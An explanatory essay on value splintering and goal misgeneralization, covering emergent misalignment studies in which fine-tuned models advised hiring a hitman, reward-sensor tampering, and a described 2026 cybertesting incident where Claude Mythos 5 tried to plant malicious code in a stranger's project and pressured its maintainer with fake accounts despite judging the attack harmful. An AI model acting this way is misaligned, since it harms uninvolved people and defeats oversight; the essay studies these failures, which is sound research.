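Many alignment researchers ask how to stop a model of human preferences from giving bad answers after a distribution shift. The commenter thinks this is one case of a difficulty that anyone building a scientific AI has to overcome, and would therefore leave it to capabilities researchers. The commenter agrees with Armstrong that the phenomenon is real but rejects the research program.

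The essay also describes how a scientific AI should act while it is unsure. The AI may not know which model of the situation is right, or whether it has even thought of the right one. Economists call this *Knightian uncertainty*. Unlike someone betting on a fair die, who knows the odds, the AI starts from probabilities that are only informed guesses. The commenter would have it keep a range of guesses and judge each plan by the most pessimistic one, as Alice's robot did with lava.

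Suppose an AI is deciding whether to offer people a drug that makes them content. The plan is worth 10 if people want contentment from any source, and −100 if they would object to this one. If p is the probability that they would object, the plan's expected value is

10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p

If the AI's guesses for p, the chance that people object, run from 2 to 20 per cent, the plan is worth 7.8 at the lowest guess and −12 at the highest, so a cautious AI rejects it. If it then asks some people and gets answers that are ten times as likely if people don't object as if they do, its highest guess falls to about 2.4 per cent. The plan's lowest value rises to 7.3, and the AI can go ahead.

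The commenter's reason for this pessimism is that a thriving city is a very unusual arrangement of matter, so an AI that acts on a mistaken model is much more likely to damage it than to improve it. The reverse is true only in places that are already worse than random. For example, grenades thrown blindly might clear part of a minefield, though they would wreck a city.

An AI with these habits would avoid plans with results outside the range of its physical models or its model of what people want. To do more, it would have to learn more about people, so it would have its own reasons to do alignment research. The commenter thinks surveys of what people want could even become the main limit on how fast technology advances.

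A related argument is that more capable learners rely on more general explanations. A weak learner can get by with a separate shortcut for each sort of example, but one that has to predict novels, court records and family quarrels does better with a few general explanations, which are more likely to hold in new situations. Such a learner would probably have a concept of happiness that doesn't depend on wedding photographs. The AI is then more likely to have the right interpretation of a goal among its candidates, which Armstrong considers the hard part. But training might not select that interpretation, since "videos of happy people" is also a fairly general concept.

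### The assumption about goals

The comment on CoinRun leaves out an assumption stated near the beginning of the essay, which considers only *value learners*. These are AI systems that try to learn what people want while acting on their current best estimate of it, which they treat as uncertain. The commenter confidently predicts doom if developers instead build a scientific AI with a fixed goal that humans wrote down.

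Without this assumption the argument fails. An AI could be an excellent scientist and still have a goal fixed on videos of happy people. It will notice when happy people and videos of them stop occurring together. It can describe the change, predict its consequences, and even explain that its developers would have wanted it to care about the people. None of this gives it a reason to revise its goal, which concerns videos, and those still exist. The comment covers an AI that can't handle splintering and one that can, but it omits an AI that handles splintering in its picture of the world and has no motive to handle it in its goal.

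A follow-up post, *Requirements for a basin of attraction to alignment*, makes the assumption explicit. A *basin of attraction* here is a set of starting points from which an AI would correct its remaining errors, just as a ball placed anywhere in a bowl rolls to the bottom. The first of the post's three core requirements is that the AI be willing to update its utility function, or whatever else it uses to rank outcomes.

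The author acknowledges two more gaps in the essay. The first is that an AI might become good at physics and computer science well before it is any good at softer subjects such as human preferences. The reply is that a value learner would recognize this weakness and use its knowledge of computer science and statistics to fix it, but that also assumes the AI is a value learner. The second gap is that the author knew of no way to build such a system using only a neural network trained by the methods of the time, and suspected that it would need symbolic reasoning and outside tools. Human researchers would still have to build a first value learner that is aligned well enough to improve itself, which is a large part of the original problem.

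In a later reply to a reader, the author stood by the basic point and asked anyone worried about a failure that seems obvious to them to explain why it wouldn't be just as obvious to an AGI value learner, which could then fix it. This is a fair demand for value learners, but other systems could recognize the failure without trying to fix it.

### Why abilities might carry over further than values

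Soares holds nearly the opposite of this optimistic view, arguing that abilities generalize further than goals. The main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, and it produced appetites for food and sex that usually had that effect. Their descendants became vastly more capable and now understand genetics well enough to state exactly what selection favoured. But they still use contraception, and their greater understanding has not made them want to pass on as many genes as possible.

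Soares also gives a reason to expect the same of AI. False beliefs eventually lead to failures, such as a bridge that falls down, and these failures correct a learner's beliefs on many subjects at once. A goal that differs from the one its designers intended leads to no such failure, at least by the AI's own standards. Better science therefore improves an AI's predictions, including its predictions of what people want, without changing its goal.

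The analogy is imperfect because developers can explain to an AI what they are selecting for, and can stop and retrain it partway through, while natural selection could do neither with humans. It does closely fit the essay's assumption, though, since humans were never trying to learn what natural selection was selecting for.

Both sides can agree that the ability to do science marks the start of serious danger. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* is also about STEM-level AGI, but it finds no obvious way to keep such a capable system from adopting dangerous strategies unless the system values human survival and flourishing for their own sake. The two sides disagree about whether an AI that understands what people mean will act on it. Language models provide some evidence, because they understand much of what people mean and researchers can test how they act.

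### When bad code leads to bad advice

*Fine-tuning* is further training that adapts a finished model to a task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the answer did not mention. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. It advised a user who was tired of her husband to hire a hitman, and it said that AIs should enslave humans. On a set of selected questions, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. The researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

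In the control experiments, models trained on secure code did not behave this way. Neither did models trained to stop refusing harmful requests, or models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues infer from this that the apparent intent behind the examples matters as well as their content. A malicious assistant would write code with a hidden flaw, but the same code is harmless if a teacher requested it.

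This is a familiar kind of underspecification. The 6,000 examples fit both "write insecure code" and "harm the user", and the teacher's request rules out the second reading. In follow-up work described in Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), other researchers found that the broader solution fitted the training data better than the narrow one and was more robust when they disturbed the model. The claim that learners prefer general explanations seems right in this case, but the general explanation was the wrong one. The same tendency would help developers whose examples supported the right one.

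The model's existing concepts seem to determine how far the bad behaviour spreads. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the spread is broad but uneven, and predicted some of the unevenness from the model's internal activity on each question before the narrow fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) attributes the effect to a feature inside the model that corresponds to a "misaligned persona", one of many types of character that language models learn from text. On either account, the model's concept of bad behaviour is intact, because without it the model could hardly misbehave so consistently across medicine, marriage and politics.

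Betley and colleagues found that weaker models gave almost no misaligned answers, while about 50 per cent of answers from GPT-4.1, the newest model they tested, were misaligned. All these models are now old, and the comparison covers only a few models under one kind of training, so it can't establish a trend. But it is evidence against the idea that ability alone protects a model from learning the wrong lesson.

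### Lowered inhibitions

In *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, Armstrong and Gorman report that they repeated the fine-tuning and got a model that seemed more uninhibited than evil. They did not explain emergent misalignment as splintering. Asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model said it would make kindness mandatory and build empathy centres. When a user who said she was Muslim asked it about God, it answered as if it were Muslim too. Sometimes it gave no answer.

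They concluded that the fine-tuning had broken the controls OpenAI had added to an underlying text predictor, so the model went back to imitating people on the internet. To test this, they generated 100 responses from each model to prompts that people and chatbots were likely to answer differently, such as a request to act drunk. They then had the unmodified GPT-4o estimate how likely each response was to be human, and it rated the fine-tuned model's responses as far more likely. The difference was significant for every religion they tried except Jedi, which they had included as a control.

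One of the original researchers objected that this was the wrong comparison. All the fine-tuned models were less coherent than GPT-4o, including the well-behaved ones trained on secure code. To support their explanation, Armstrong and Gorman would have to show that the insecure-code model was more human-like than those controls. They agreed that this was worth investigating and admitted that their theory didn't fit another experiment, in which fine-tuning on number sequences with bad associations, such as 666, had a similar effect.

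A later result is even harder to explain by lost inhibitions. Betley and colleagues gave the same fine-tuning to a *base model*, a text predictor that has had no training in how to behave as an assistant. It had no such inhibitions to lose, yet it gave misaligned answers at a high rate after training on insecure code and did not after training on secure code. The researchers had to put their questions inside code to get usable answers, so the test was somewhat artificial. Lost inhibitions may still account for some of the odd behaviour that Armstrong and Gorman observed, but they can't be the whole cause.

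### A correct judgement that didn't change the action

A 2026 incident is a more direct test of the gap between understanding and action. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model also had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

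In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise. If it had believed this, the attack might have been an honest mistake about the facts. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested that explanation by replaying the incident in a simulation without internet access. During long tasks, the model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers inserted up to 16 pieces of information into this summary, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they either let the model continue or asked it directly about the situation.

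After about four additions of facts showing why the attack should be prohibited, Mythos 5 classified it as harmful and out of scope more often than not, but its rate of attack did not fall. With all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added an instruction not to attack, it continued in only three of 25 runs.

Five of the six other models in the main comparison also attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The result depended partly on the question's wording, since the gap between answers and actions was clear in only three models when the question was just whether the maintainer was real.

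This is a problem for the argument from scientific ability, which assumes that a capable AI will weigh rival hypotheses fairly. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 bad reasons that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such a file. Another was that the exercise had to be solvable, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was part of the exercise. Every bad reason favoured the conclusion that let the model carry on. Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", and Anthropic had found similarly biased reasoning in earlier incidents. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs with an attack included any explicit reasoning about harm.

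The researchers then tested eight models on 100 simulated scenarios of the same general kind.

| Model | Runs in which it attempted the full attack | Main reason it gave when it stopped short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
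| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 looks like the optimists' harmless AI, because it mostly gave up when it ran into difficulties. But its more capable successors, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, attempted the attack more often. Anthropic's models attempted it less often after Mythos 5, which might mean that better training or greater ability had reduced the problem. Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had, because those later models were also much better at recognizing a test of their alignment. GPT-6 Astra's result is also uncertain, because in 89 per cent of its runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated.

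A defender of the essay can fairly answer that Mythos 5 is not a value learner. If it had treated its task as evidence about what people wanted, learning that the maintainer was real should have changed its plan. This case doesn't refute the essay's conditional claim, but that claim gives no assurance about AI systems trained in other ways.

The incident does not look like a case of a concept splintering either. If "harm" or "real person" had stopped making sense in this setting, the model should have given confused answers even when it had the facts. Instead, it applied both concepts correctly to a strange situation and attacked anyway. Better extrapolation would have given it a judgement it could already produce when asked.

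Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's alignment training may have generalized less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, which would be an ordinary out-of-distribution failure. They also suspect that training favoured models that reason their way to whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, though their evidence for this is indirect because they lacked details of how Anthropic trained the model. If this second suspicion is right, the fault is closer to structural failure, as with the surgical ink, because the biased reasoning earned better results in training. A method for choosing among goals that fit the training equally well would not remove a habit that fits the training better than the alternatives do.

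## Cases that distribution shift may not cover

Koen Holtman, the reader who thought splintering was only weakly linked to out-of-distribution behaviour, gave a counterexample. A classifier trained on small colour photographs in which every cat is black and every dog is white will learn to sort the animals by colour. Photographs of white cats, black dogs, and cats that look a bit like pandas are well outside its training distribution. The classifier labels the white cats as dogs, but its model has not changed. In Armstrong's notation, it still has the same features F and probabilities Q.

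A system may also revise its own features, for instance by splitting one into two, while still receiving the same kind of input. Holtman suggested that going out of distribution happens to a classifier, whereas splintering is something a learning system does to itself. He also offered a looser reading, in which either a change in the inputs or a revision of the model can cause splintering. Some of Armstrong's proposed measures would detect both causes, and others would detect only revisions of the model.

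| | Features stay the same | Features change |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs stay the same | A robot sorts another ordinary batch of rubes and bleggs | An AI works out from familiar footage that people and films of people are separate things |
| Inputs change | Holtman's classifier sees its first white cat | A robot learns to detect metals just as rubes containing vanadium start to arrive |

If value splintering includes a phenomenon that distribution shift leaves out, it would be in the top right cell. Armstrong, who had the most reason to separate the two problems, didn't press the point. He asked why the distinction mattered, since a lesson about one situation might apply to the other. Holtman, a reader who was thinking about design, replied that it matters for prevention. Engineers can keep a system from going out of distribution by improving its surroundings or having it detect unfamiliar inputs,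 but they have to change how it learns to keep it from splintering its own goal. Holtman agreed that once either has happened, the remedies may be much the same, such as switching the system off. Armstrong said he was mainly interested in what an AI could do for itself at that point, without anyone switching it off.

### Preventing a change of model from changing the goal

Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) shows what such a design could look like. The AI plans inside a learned model of the world, which may be in a format nobody can read. The designers require only that one small part of it stay interpretable. The sensor readings in the model must match the corresponding readings from the real world, both now and after any action the AI might take. The reward refers only to those readings, so the AI can rebuild everything else in its model without changing its goal.

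The drawback is that the AI then has a reason to tamper with its sensors. In Holtman's example, an AI gets its reward from a sensor that counts paperclips. It could make more paperclips, alter the sensor, or alter its own hardware to register a higher count directly. Even a 1 per cent chance of registering 10^10000 paperclips has a higher expected reward than making real ones. Holtman's partial remedy is to cap the reward at a high estimate of what the AI could really produce, say 5,000 paperclips per time step. If tampering has a 1 per cent chance of success and earns nothing otherwise, its expected reward is then at most 50 per step, so an AI that can make 4,000 paperclips has little reason to try it.

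None of this would help a classifier handle white cats, so Holtman is right that prevention can differ. But he also described tying the reward to sensor readings as common practice in machine learning, so the practice is weak support for a new research program. The design also depends on a familiar inductive bias, a preference for compact models. The readings have to match for every possible action, but the AI has observed the results of only some. Holtman relies on this preference to exclude a giant lookup table, which could reproduce every past observation and still be useless for predicting the next one.

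### Whether a change of model is also a shift

A critic can argue that the top right cell still involves distribution shift if we measure the inputs to the part of the AI that computes its reward. This reward component usually receives a processed description of the world, so if further training changes how the AI describes a scene, the component receives new inputs even though the camera footage is the same. Planning also gives it new inputs. When the AI first considers filling a warehouse with servers that play clips of laughter, the reward component has to score an imagined scene unlike anything in training.

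Chen and Xia (2026) point out in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that their theory of distribution shift applies equally to raw data and to the representations that another learned system produces. A change in the AI's model can therefore count as a shift in the inputs to its reward function. A monitor that checks only the camera footage would still miss this shift, which is a practical reason to put monitors inside the system as well.

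Treating value splintering as distribution shift works less well when the AI gains a feature. Chen and Xia measure distances between old and new inputs, so both must be described in the same space. A robot that learns to detect metals can re-examine the old rubes and fill in the missing entry, and the distance can then be measured as usual. If an old feature has no successor, as with the Greek element of fire, someone has to supply a translation before any distance can be measured. Armstrong's map q between models can represent that translation, but his formalism doesn't provide a way to find it.

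The right-hand column of the table also depends on how one describes the system, since most neural networks have a fixed F. Holtman thought that F would change more naturally in networks that add nodes or in programs that build causal diagrams as they learn. In an ordinary network, "a new feature" has to refer to something in the network's internal activity. For example, the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin had the coin on its screen whenever it came near, but its internal representation probably left the coin out. If more training added the coin to that representation, Armstrong could call the change a new feature, and an engineer could call it a weight update.

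Changes of concept with no new evidence are probably also rarer than the table suggests. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong's example of a broken concept was inertial mass, which made sense in Newton's universe but broke down after the discovery, by measurement, that light has the same speed however the observer moves. A change of model that begins without new data may also soon produce some. Armstrong observes in his 2020 post that a more capable AI can operate in a wider range of environments, so it will reach situations that its training never included. The change of model remains a distinct cause, but by the time it does harm, some set of inputs has usually shifted too.

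### Covariate shift and concept shift

After hearing a talk by Armstrong, Holtman concluded that Armstrong was really interested in changes to people's own concepts. If people start to disagree about what a long-used moral word means, how should an AI find out, and what should it do next?

Machine learning calls one version of this *concept shift*. P(x) is how often each input x occurs, and P(y|x) is the probability that y is the correct label for x. In concept shift, P(y|x) changes. For example, a factory's customers might change their minds, so that the same red cubes now count as rejects. In *covariate shift*, as *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) defines it, P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. This happens if the factory starts to receive more bleggs.

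These definitions work well while the old and new inputs overlap. Chen and Xia show that the usual measure of concept shift breaks down when they don't. That measure is

concept shift = E[ |f_S(x) − f_T(x)| ]

Here f_S is the labelling rule in the old setting, f_T is the rule in the new one, and E is the average over inputs from the new setting. The old data don't constrain f_S(x) when the input x never occurred in the old setting, so the average can take any value.

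For example, suppose the rube factory's old setting contained only red cubes, labelled 1, and blue eggs, labelled 0. The new setting contains equal numbers of blue cubes and red eggs, and the supervisor labels the cubes 1 and the eggs 0. The concept shift is 0 if the old rule was "label cubes 1", and 1, the largest possible value, if it was "label red things 1". The old data fit both rules, so nobody can say whether the concept has shifted until they decide how the old concept extends to the new objects. Value extrapolation is meant to answer that question. The standard definition therefore includes this part of Armstrong's problem but doesn't solve it.

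Chen and Xia repair the definition by pairing old inputs with nearby new ones and comparing labels within each pair:

concept shift = E[ W(P_S(y|x_S), P_T(y|x_T)) ]

The average is now over pairs of an old input x_S and a new input x_T, and W measures how far apart their labels are. The pairing minimizes the total distance between paired inputs, plus a penalty that keeps the pairing from being too rigid. Suppose the distance between two objects is the number of features, colour and shape, in which they differ. A red cube is then as close to a red egg as to a blue cube, and the method pairs it with each half the time. Half of all pairs have matching labels, so the concept shift is 0.5. It would also be 0.5 if the supervisor had labelled the new objects by colour.

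If a difference in shape counts for more than a difference in colour, the method pairs cubes mostly with cubes, and the concept shift falls towards 0 when the penalty is small. The repaired definition always gives an answer, but the answer depends on someone's choice of distance, just as Armstrong's definition of splintering depends on what someone counts as "natural".

The repaired measure also needs labels from the new setting, as does the ordinary test of out-of-distribution generalization, which measures the system's average error there. White cats were already cats before the classifier saw one, so people can in principle supply the correct label, but some questions about values have no correct answer settled in advance.

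### Preferences that people have not settled

Armstrong's 2020 post calls these preferences "fundamentally underdefined", as opposed to merely unexpressed. The happy videos involve an unexpressed preference, because any of the developers could say that they meant the people.

Both kinds occur together in Armstrong's *Beyond the human training distribution*. Developers train an AI to run a company and raise its share price. It has the company make semi-sentient teddy bears that serve as personal assistants and are grown partly from cloned human brain tissue. As the AI planned from the start, the government bans the teddies, the company closes, and the shareholders are left with the only ones in existence, which bring them status and manage their social media accounts very well.

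The AI has unexpectedly given shareholders something other than a high share price, but people could compare what the teddies are worth to their owners with the value the shares lost. Whether it was right to create the teddies is a separate question. Armstrong was uneasy about the human tissue, noted that people already keep less sentient animals as pets, and wanted to know more about what the teddies could feel. He thought he could decide either way, and that people's conclusions in such cases may depend on how they heard the story and which comparison came to mind first.

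Such a preference can be both strong and underdefined. A set of Armstrong's slides gives the example of a Croatian, communist, Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s. While Yugoslavia existed, one person could hold all three loyalties with conviction and never rank them. When Croatia declared independence in 1991, that person had to choose, and their earlier opinions may not have determined the choice. Law has similar gaps. Armstrong's favourite example is the start of the American Civil War, when nobody had settled whether the president could use force to stop states from leaving the Union. Lincoln's predecessor held that secession was illegal but that the federal government couldn't prevent it. Lincoln claimed war powers to prevent it. Both men could reach their positions by extending existing precedents.

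Armstrong calls these values underdefined rather than undefined, because many answers remain clearly wrong. He told Filan that the Mona Lisa's value in human lives is an open question for anyone who hasn't worked it out. But hardly any of the answers people might give would lead to a world without art or a world without people. He also can't say whether someone with no sense of identity could be happy, but he is sure that a statue of a happy person is not happy.

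People have used the word "honour" for reputation, chastity, vengeance, personal integrity, and keeping a code. Armstrong asks how badly things would have gone if Homer had programmed an ancient Greek AI to increase people's honour. A society that once praised vengeance and now condemns it has gone through a concept shift, and the label is fairly clear both before and after. But while the parts of the concept are separating, people may not agree on whether a man who keeps every promise but refuses to avenge his brother is honourable.

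Armstrong described people's instincts about fairness as so dependent on the situation that a storyteller can make almost any behaviour seem fair or unfair. Equality before the law is a simple principle drawn from those instincts, but it leaves some of them out, since it permits a great deal of inequality. He doubted that people starting again from the same instincts would reach the same principle. If he was right, legal equality was a good extension of earlier values but not the only one available, and a test that counted every other extension as an error would have been wrong.

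He thought that human rights have been fairly easy to extend because the line between humans and other animals is clear in practice. The fiercest disputes are about embryos and fetuses, where the line is unclear. If Neanderthals had survived in large numbers, with different abilities and perhaps different values, the concept would be much harder to apply. People could then draw the boundary more widely. With intelligent chimpanzees, they could also choose not to create them. Courts can't always avoid the hard case. Leshem (2026), in *Laws Shifting Circles*, connects the history of legal status to current battles over abortion, environmental protection and AI, and calls for both agency and humility in future decisions. The call for agency implies that whoever decides a being's status is partly creating the answer.

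A moral realist would object that the right answer exists and people just haven't found it. The philosophical difference is large, but a researcher who wants to score an AI's answer still has no label y to use.

### Learning from people who disagree

Machine learning researchers can work without a single true label. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) notes that the field long assumed every item had one. Many researchers now treat disagreement among the people who label data as information. P(y|x) is then the proportion of people who would give each answer, which is well defined even if they never agree.

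*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition run on this basis. In one task, four people rated how close two questions were in meaning, on a scale from −5 to 5. For "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" they answered −1, −3, 5 and 4. The average, 1.25, is far from all four ratings. The competition therefore scored programs on how well they predicted the whole spread of answers. A program that put all its probability on a rating of 1 would be off by 3.25 points on average, while one that gave each of the four ratings a quarter of the probability would be exactly right. Programs could also compete to predict each person's answer.

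Some disagreement comes from carelessness, and newer methods try to separate it from real differences of opinion. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) estimates a separate true label for each group of people, along with how often each person answers without trying. It was tested on simulated data with 150 people, about a fifth of them in a minority group. As the groups disagreed on more items, older methods lost more of the minority's answers, while NUTMEG recovered most of them. Its estimates of each person's reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the truth, compared with 0.58 for the most similar older method.

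This answers part of Armstrong's challenge. If half the population thinks the teddies are acceptable and half is appalled, an AI can learn that they disagree, and researchers can check whether it has. But Ivey and colleagues assume that each group has one correct label, and they created those labels themselves in their simulation. Armstrong's underdefined preferences can occur within a single person.

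Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, make the assumption easier to see. They treat labelling as measurement:

Y_ijt = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

Y_ijt is the label that person i gives to item j on occasion t, and μ_j is the true label. The other terms are errors that come from the item's difficulty (β), the person's lasting tendencies (ρ), and passing circumstances such as tiredness (σ). Chew and colleagues also propose a version in which the true label differs from person to person, and a test to help decide which version suits a task.

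Suppose a woman would approve of the teddies after being reminded of pets, but disapprove after hearing about the brain tissue. This model includes that difference in σ, along with the effects of tiredness. That is reasonable if she has a settled view that the reminders disturb. But if the reminders produce her view, there is no true label for her answers to deviate from, even in the version of the model that gives her a label of her own.

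A researcher can drop the true label and train the model to predict the spread of people's answers, as *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) does. One could extend this to a single person by defining P(y|x) as the chance of each answer across all the ways of putting the question. P(y|x) then depends on how often each way occurs. If most people hear about the brain tissue first, it will favour a ban. An AI that controls how people hear about the teddies can therefore change the label it is supposed to predict.

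A perfect prediction also doesn't settle what to do. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) points out that scores of this kind measure whether a model's predictions match the spread of human judgements, not how good its decisions are. An AI that correctly predicted that 55 per cent of people would approve of the teddies would still have to decide whether to make them. It could do so by weighing the possible mistakes. If making them wrongly is ten times as bad as wrongly holding back, the expected loss is 0.45 × 10 = 4.5 for making them and 0.55 × 1 = 0.55 for holding back, so it should hold back. But the factor of ten is another value judgement, and people may not have settled that either.

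### Who should decide

A critic can accept all this and still deny that it is a problem for engineers. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, divide alignment into the normative problem of which values AI systems should have and the technical problem of how to make the systems act on them. Whether to create semi-sentient teddies is a normative question. If no extension of people's values is yet correct, using an algorithm to pick one means making a moral or political choice for them, and better generalization can't justify that choice.

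More data on people's preferences may not justify a particular way of applying a value to a new case. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences fail to capture the full meaning of human values. With honour, for example, a record of which acts people preferred could leave out what they thought was honourable about those acts, which they would need in order to argue about the new case.

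Armstrong replies that a powerful AI can't wait for people to finish the argument. Its plans have side effects, and it has to decide which ones to prevent. Suppose the cheapest company it could set up would hire someone who would spend the salary on making teddies. The AI would have to either spend more to avoid hiring that person or allow the teddies to be made. Some open questions also have very high stakes. Armstrong imagines imperfect computer copies of people's brains, which would end death but might alter personalities or erase memories. People would want to think that through before anyone acted on an answer.

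This leaves engineers with the narrower task of building an AI that recognizes when a question is still open, avoids the answers that nearly everyone rejects, and does as little as possible to close off the rest. Researchers could score this without a true label for every case. An AI would fail if it hacked the stock ticker or filled a city with smiling statues, but it would lose no points for choosing either side on the teddies, provided it had reported that the question was unsettled. An ordinary accuracy score can't measure this because it requires one right answer, and testing whether an AI can predict the spread of opinion doesn't measure it either. This is the clearest way in which handling value splintering requires something that standard tests of generalization don't measure, but it applies only to underdefined values. Armstrong's best-known examples, the happy videos and the coin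 at the end of the level, both have a right answer that their designers could have stated in a sentence.

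## Whether methods built for the problem differ from existing ones

The happy videos and the coin both have right answers, so researchers can test whether a program finds those answers. People inside and outside Aligned AI have tried, and both groups use the same example to motivate their work. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a thin drain that is visible on X-rays. One program that seemed to detect collapsed lungs was detecting the drains instead, which made it useless for patients who still needed a diagnosis. Franklin et al. call this value splintering, while Lee et al. attribute it to underspecified data.

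If value splintering needs its own methods, the ones Aligned AI developed should work differently from mainstream methods or succeed where those fail.

### Double MNIST and happy faces

Armstrong's task with matching pairs of digits is called double MNIST, after MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. He gave Filan no scores for it, and valued it mainly for what he learned from it about unlabelled data. A program can't learn from an unlabelled picture of a zero above a one which digit the labels refer to, but it can learn that the top and bottom digits can vary separately.

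Armstrong said he had never thought of unlabelled data that way before, though he could connect the idea with earlier work in philosophy and computer science. He said his team could do the task with "relatively standard gradient descent methods", which adjust a network in small steps to reduce its error. He had not been sure this would work.

The next task grew out of a toy model of wireheading. An AI is rewarded for pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" on them, then learns to change the text, so it can put "happy" on a picture of someone who isn't smiling. Aligned AI's *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* turned this into a public test called HappyFaces. In the labelled pictures, every smiling face has "HAPPY" written across it and every unsmiling face has "SAD". The unlabelled pictures include all four combinations. The program must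 produce two classifiers, one for faces and one for text, without being told that these are the relevant features. A person can then show which classifier was intended by classifying a single unsmiling face marked "HAPPY".

That answer identifies the program's whole task. Aligned AI contrasted this with a system that requests a label for each unfamiliar picture and learns only about that picture.

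The difficulty depends on the *mix rate*, the share of unlabelled pictures in which the face and the word conflict. At a mix rate of 10 per cent, 900 out of 1,000 unlabelled pictures still fit the old correlation. A program can score 75 per cent without separating the features at all. If both of its classifiers read the text, for example, it gets all of the text questions and half of the face questions right. When the benchmark came out, the best result was 92.5 per cent at a mix rate of 10 per cent, with an average of 90.3 per cent over mix rates from 0 to 30 per cent.

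Aligned AI obtained these figures by comparing its own unpublished method with DivDis, which Lee et al. had developed for underspecified data. So the company was competing with mainstream research on a shared task from the beginning. It named DivDis as an existing algorithm that could perform the task, and noted that DivDis tends to work best at a mix rate of about 50 per cent.

A reader of the announcement thought the task belonged to another established field, clustering. One could sort the unlabelled pictures into four clusters by appearance, then use the labelled pictures to identify two of them, the smiling "HAPPY" faces and the unsmiling "SAD" ones. There are two ways to assign the remaining clusters, and each gives one of the desired classifiers. The reader didn't expect this simple version to win, because it ignores the labels while forming the clusters, but pointed out that researchers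 already study clustering methods that use some labels. The method works only if the clusters are distinct, and a task with more than two features would need more clusters and more classifiers.

Someone else asked how to stop contestants from cropping the pictures so that one classifier saw only the face and the other only the text. The benchmark's developers said this would be cheating, because contestants would be using their own knowledge of the features. A reader objected that anyone buying a safety system would want it to include such knowledge. The developers agreed, and explained they intended the benchmark as a toy model of monitoring. Engineers who knew the subject would build the main system, and the algorithm would help them when its features unexpectedly stopped being correlated after release. This use differs somewhat from the one most robustness researchers have in mind, but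 it doesn't require a different algorithm.

For some time outsiders couldn't tell what the company's algorithm was. In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman recreated an old story about a military program that was meant to find tanks in forests but learned to judge the weather instead. They trained a classifier on photographs of tanks on bright days and empty forests on dark ones, and it learned to measure brightness. When they added unlabelled pictures, their method produced another classifier that detected tanks. A person could tell which classifier detected tanks from the two pictures on which they disagreed most. When a reader asked how the method worked, Leask and colleagues replied that a forthcoming paper would give the details.

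### DivDis and D-BAT

The rival methods were already public. DivDis, short for "Diversify and Disambiguate", uses a neural network with several *heads*. The heads share the layers that extract features from a picture, but each has its own final layer and gives its own answer. The method has three steps:

1. Every head learns to predict the labels on the old examples.
2. At the same time, a penalty pushes the heads to give statistically independent answers on the new, unlabelled examples.
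3. After training, the program finds the new examples on which the heads disagree most, asks a person to label a few of them, and keeps the head that gets the most right.

The first two steps minimize a single quantity:

loss = Σᵢ L_label(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ L_reg(fᵢ)

Here fᵢ is the i-th head, and L_label is its error on the labelled examples. L_reg stops a head from giving the same answer to every new example, by comparing how often it gives each answer with how often the designers expect that answer. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties. The middle term is the *mutual information* between two heads:

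L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) = D_KL( p(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) ‖ p(ŷᵢ) p(ŷⱼ) )

The two heads' answers on new examples are ŷᵢ and ŷⱼ. D_KL measures the gap between how often each pair of answers occurs and how often it would occur if the two answers were independent.

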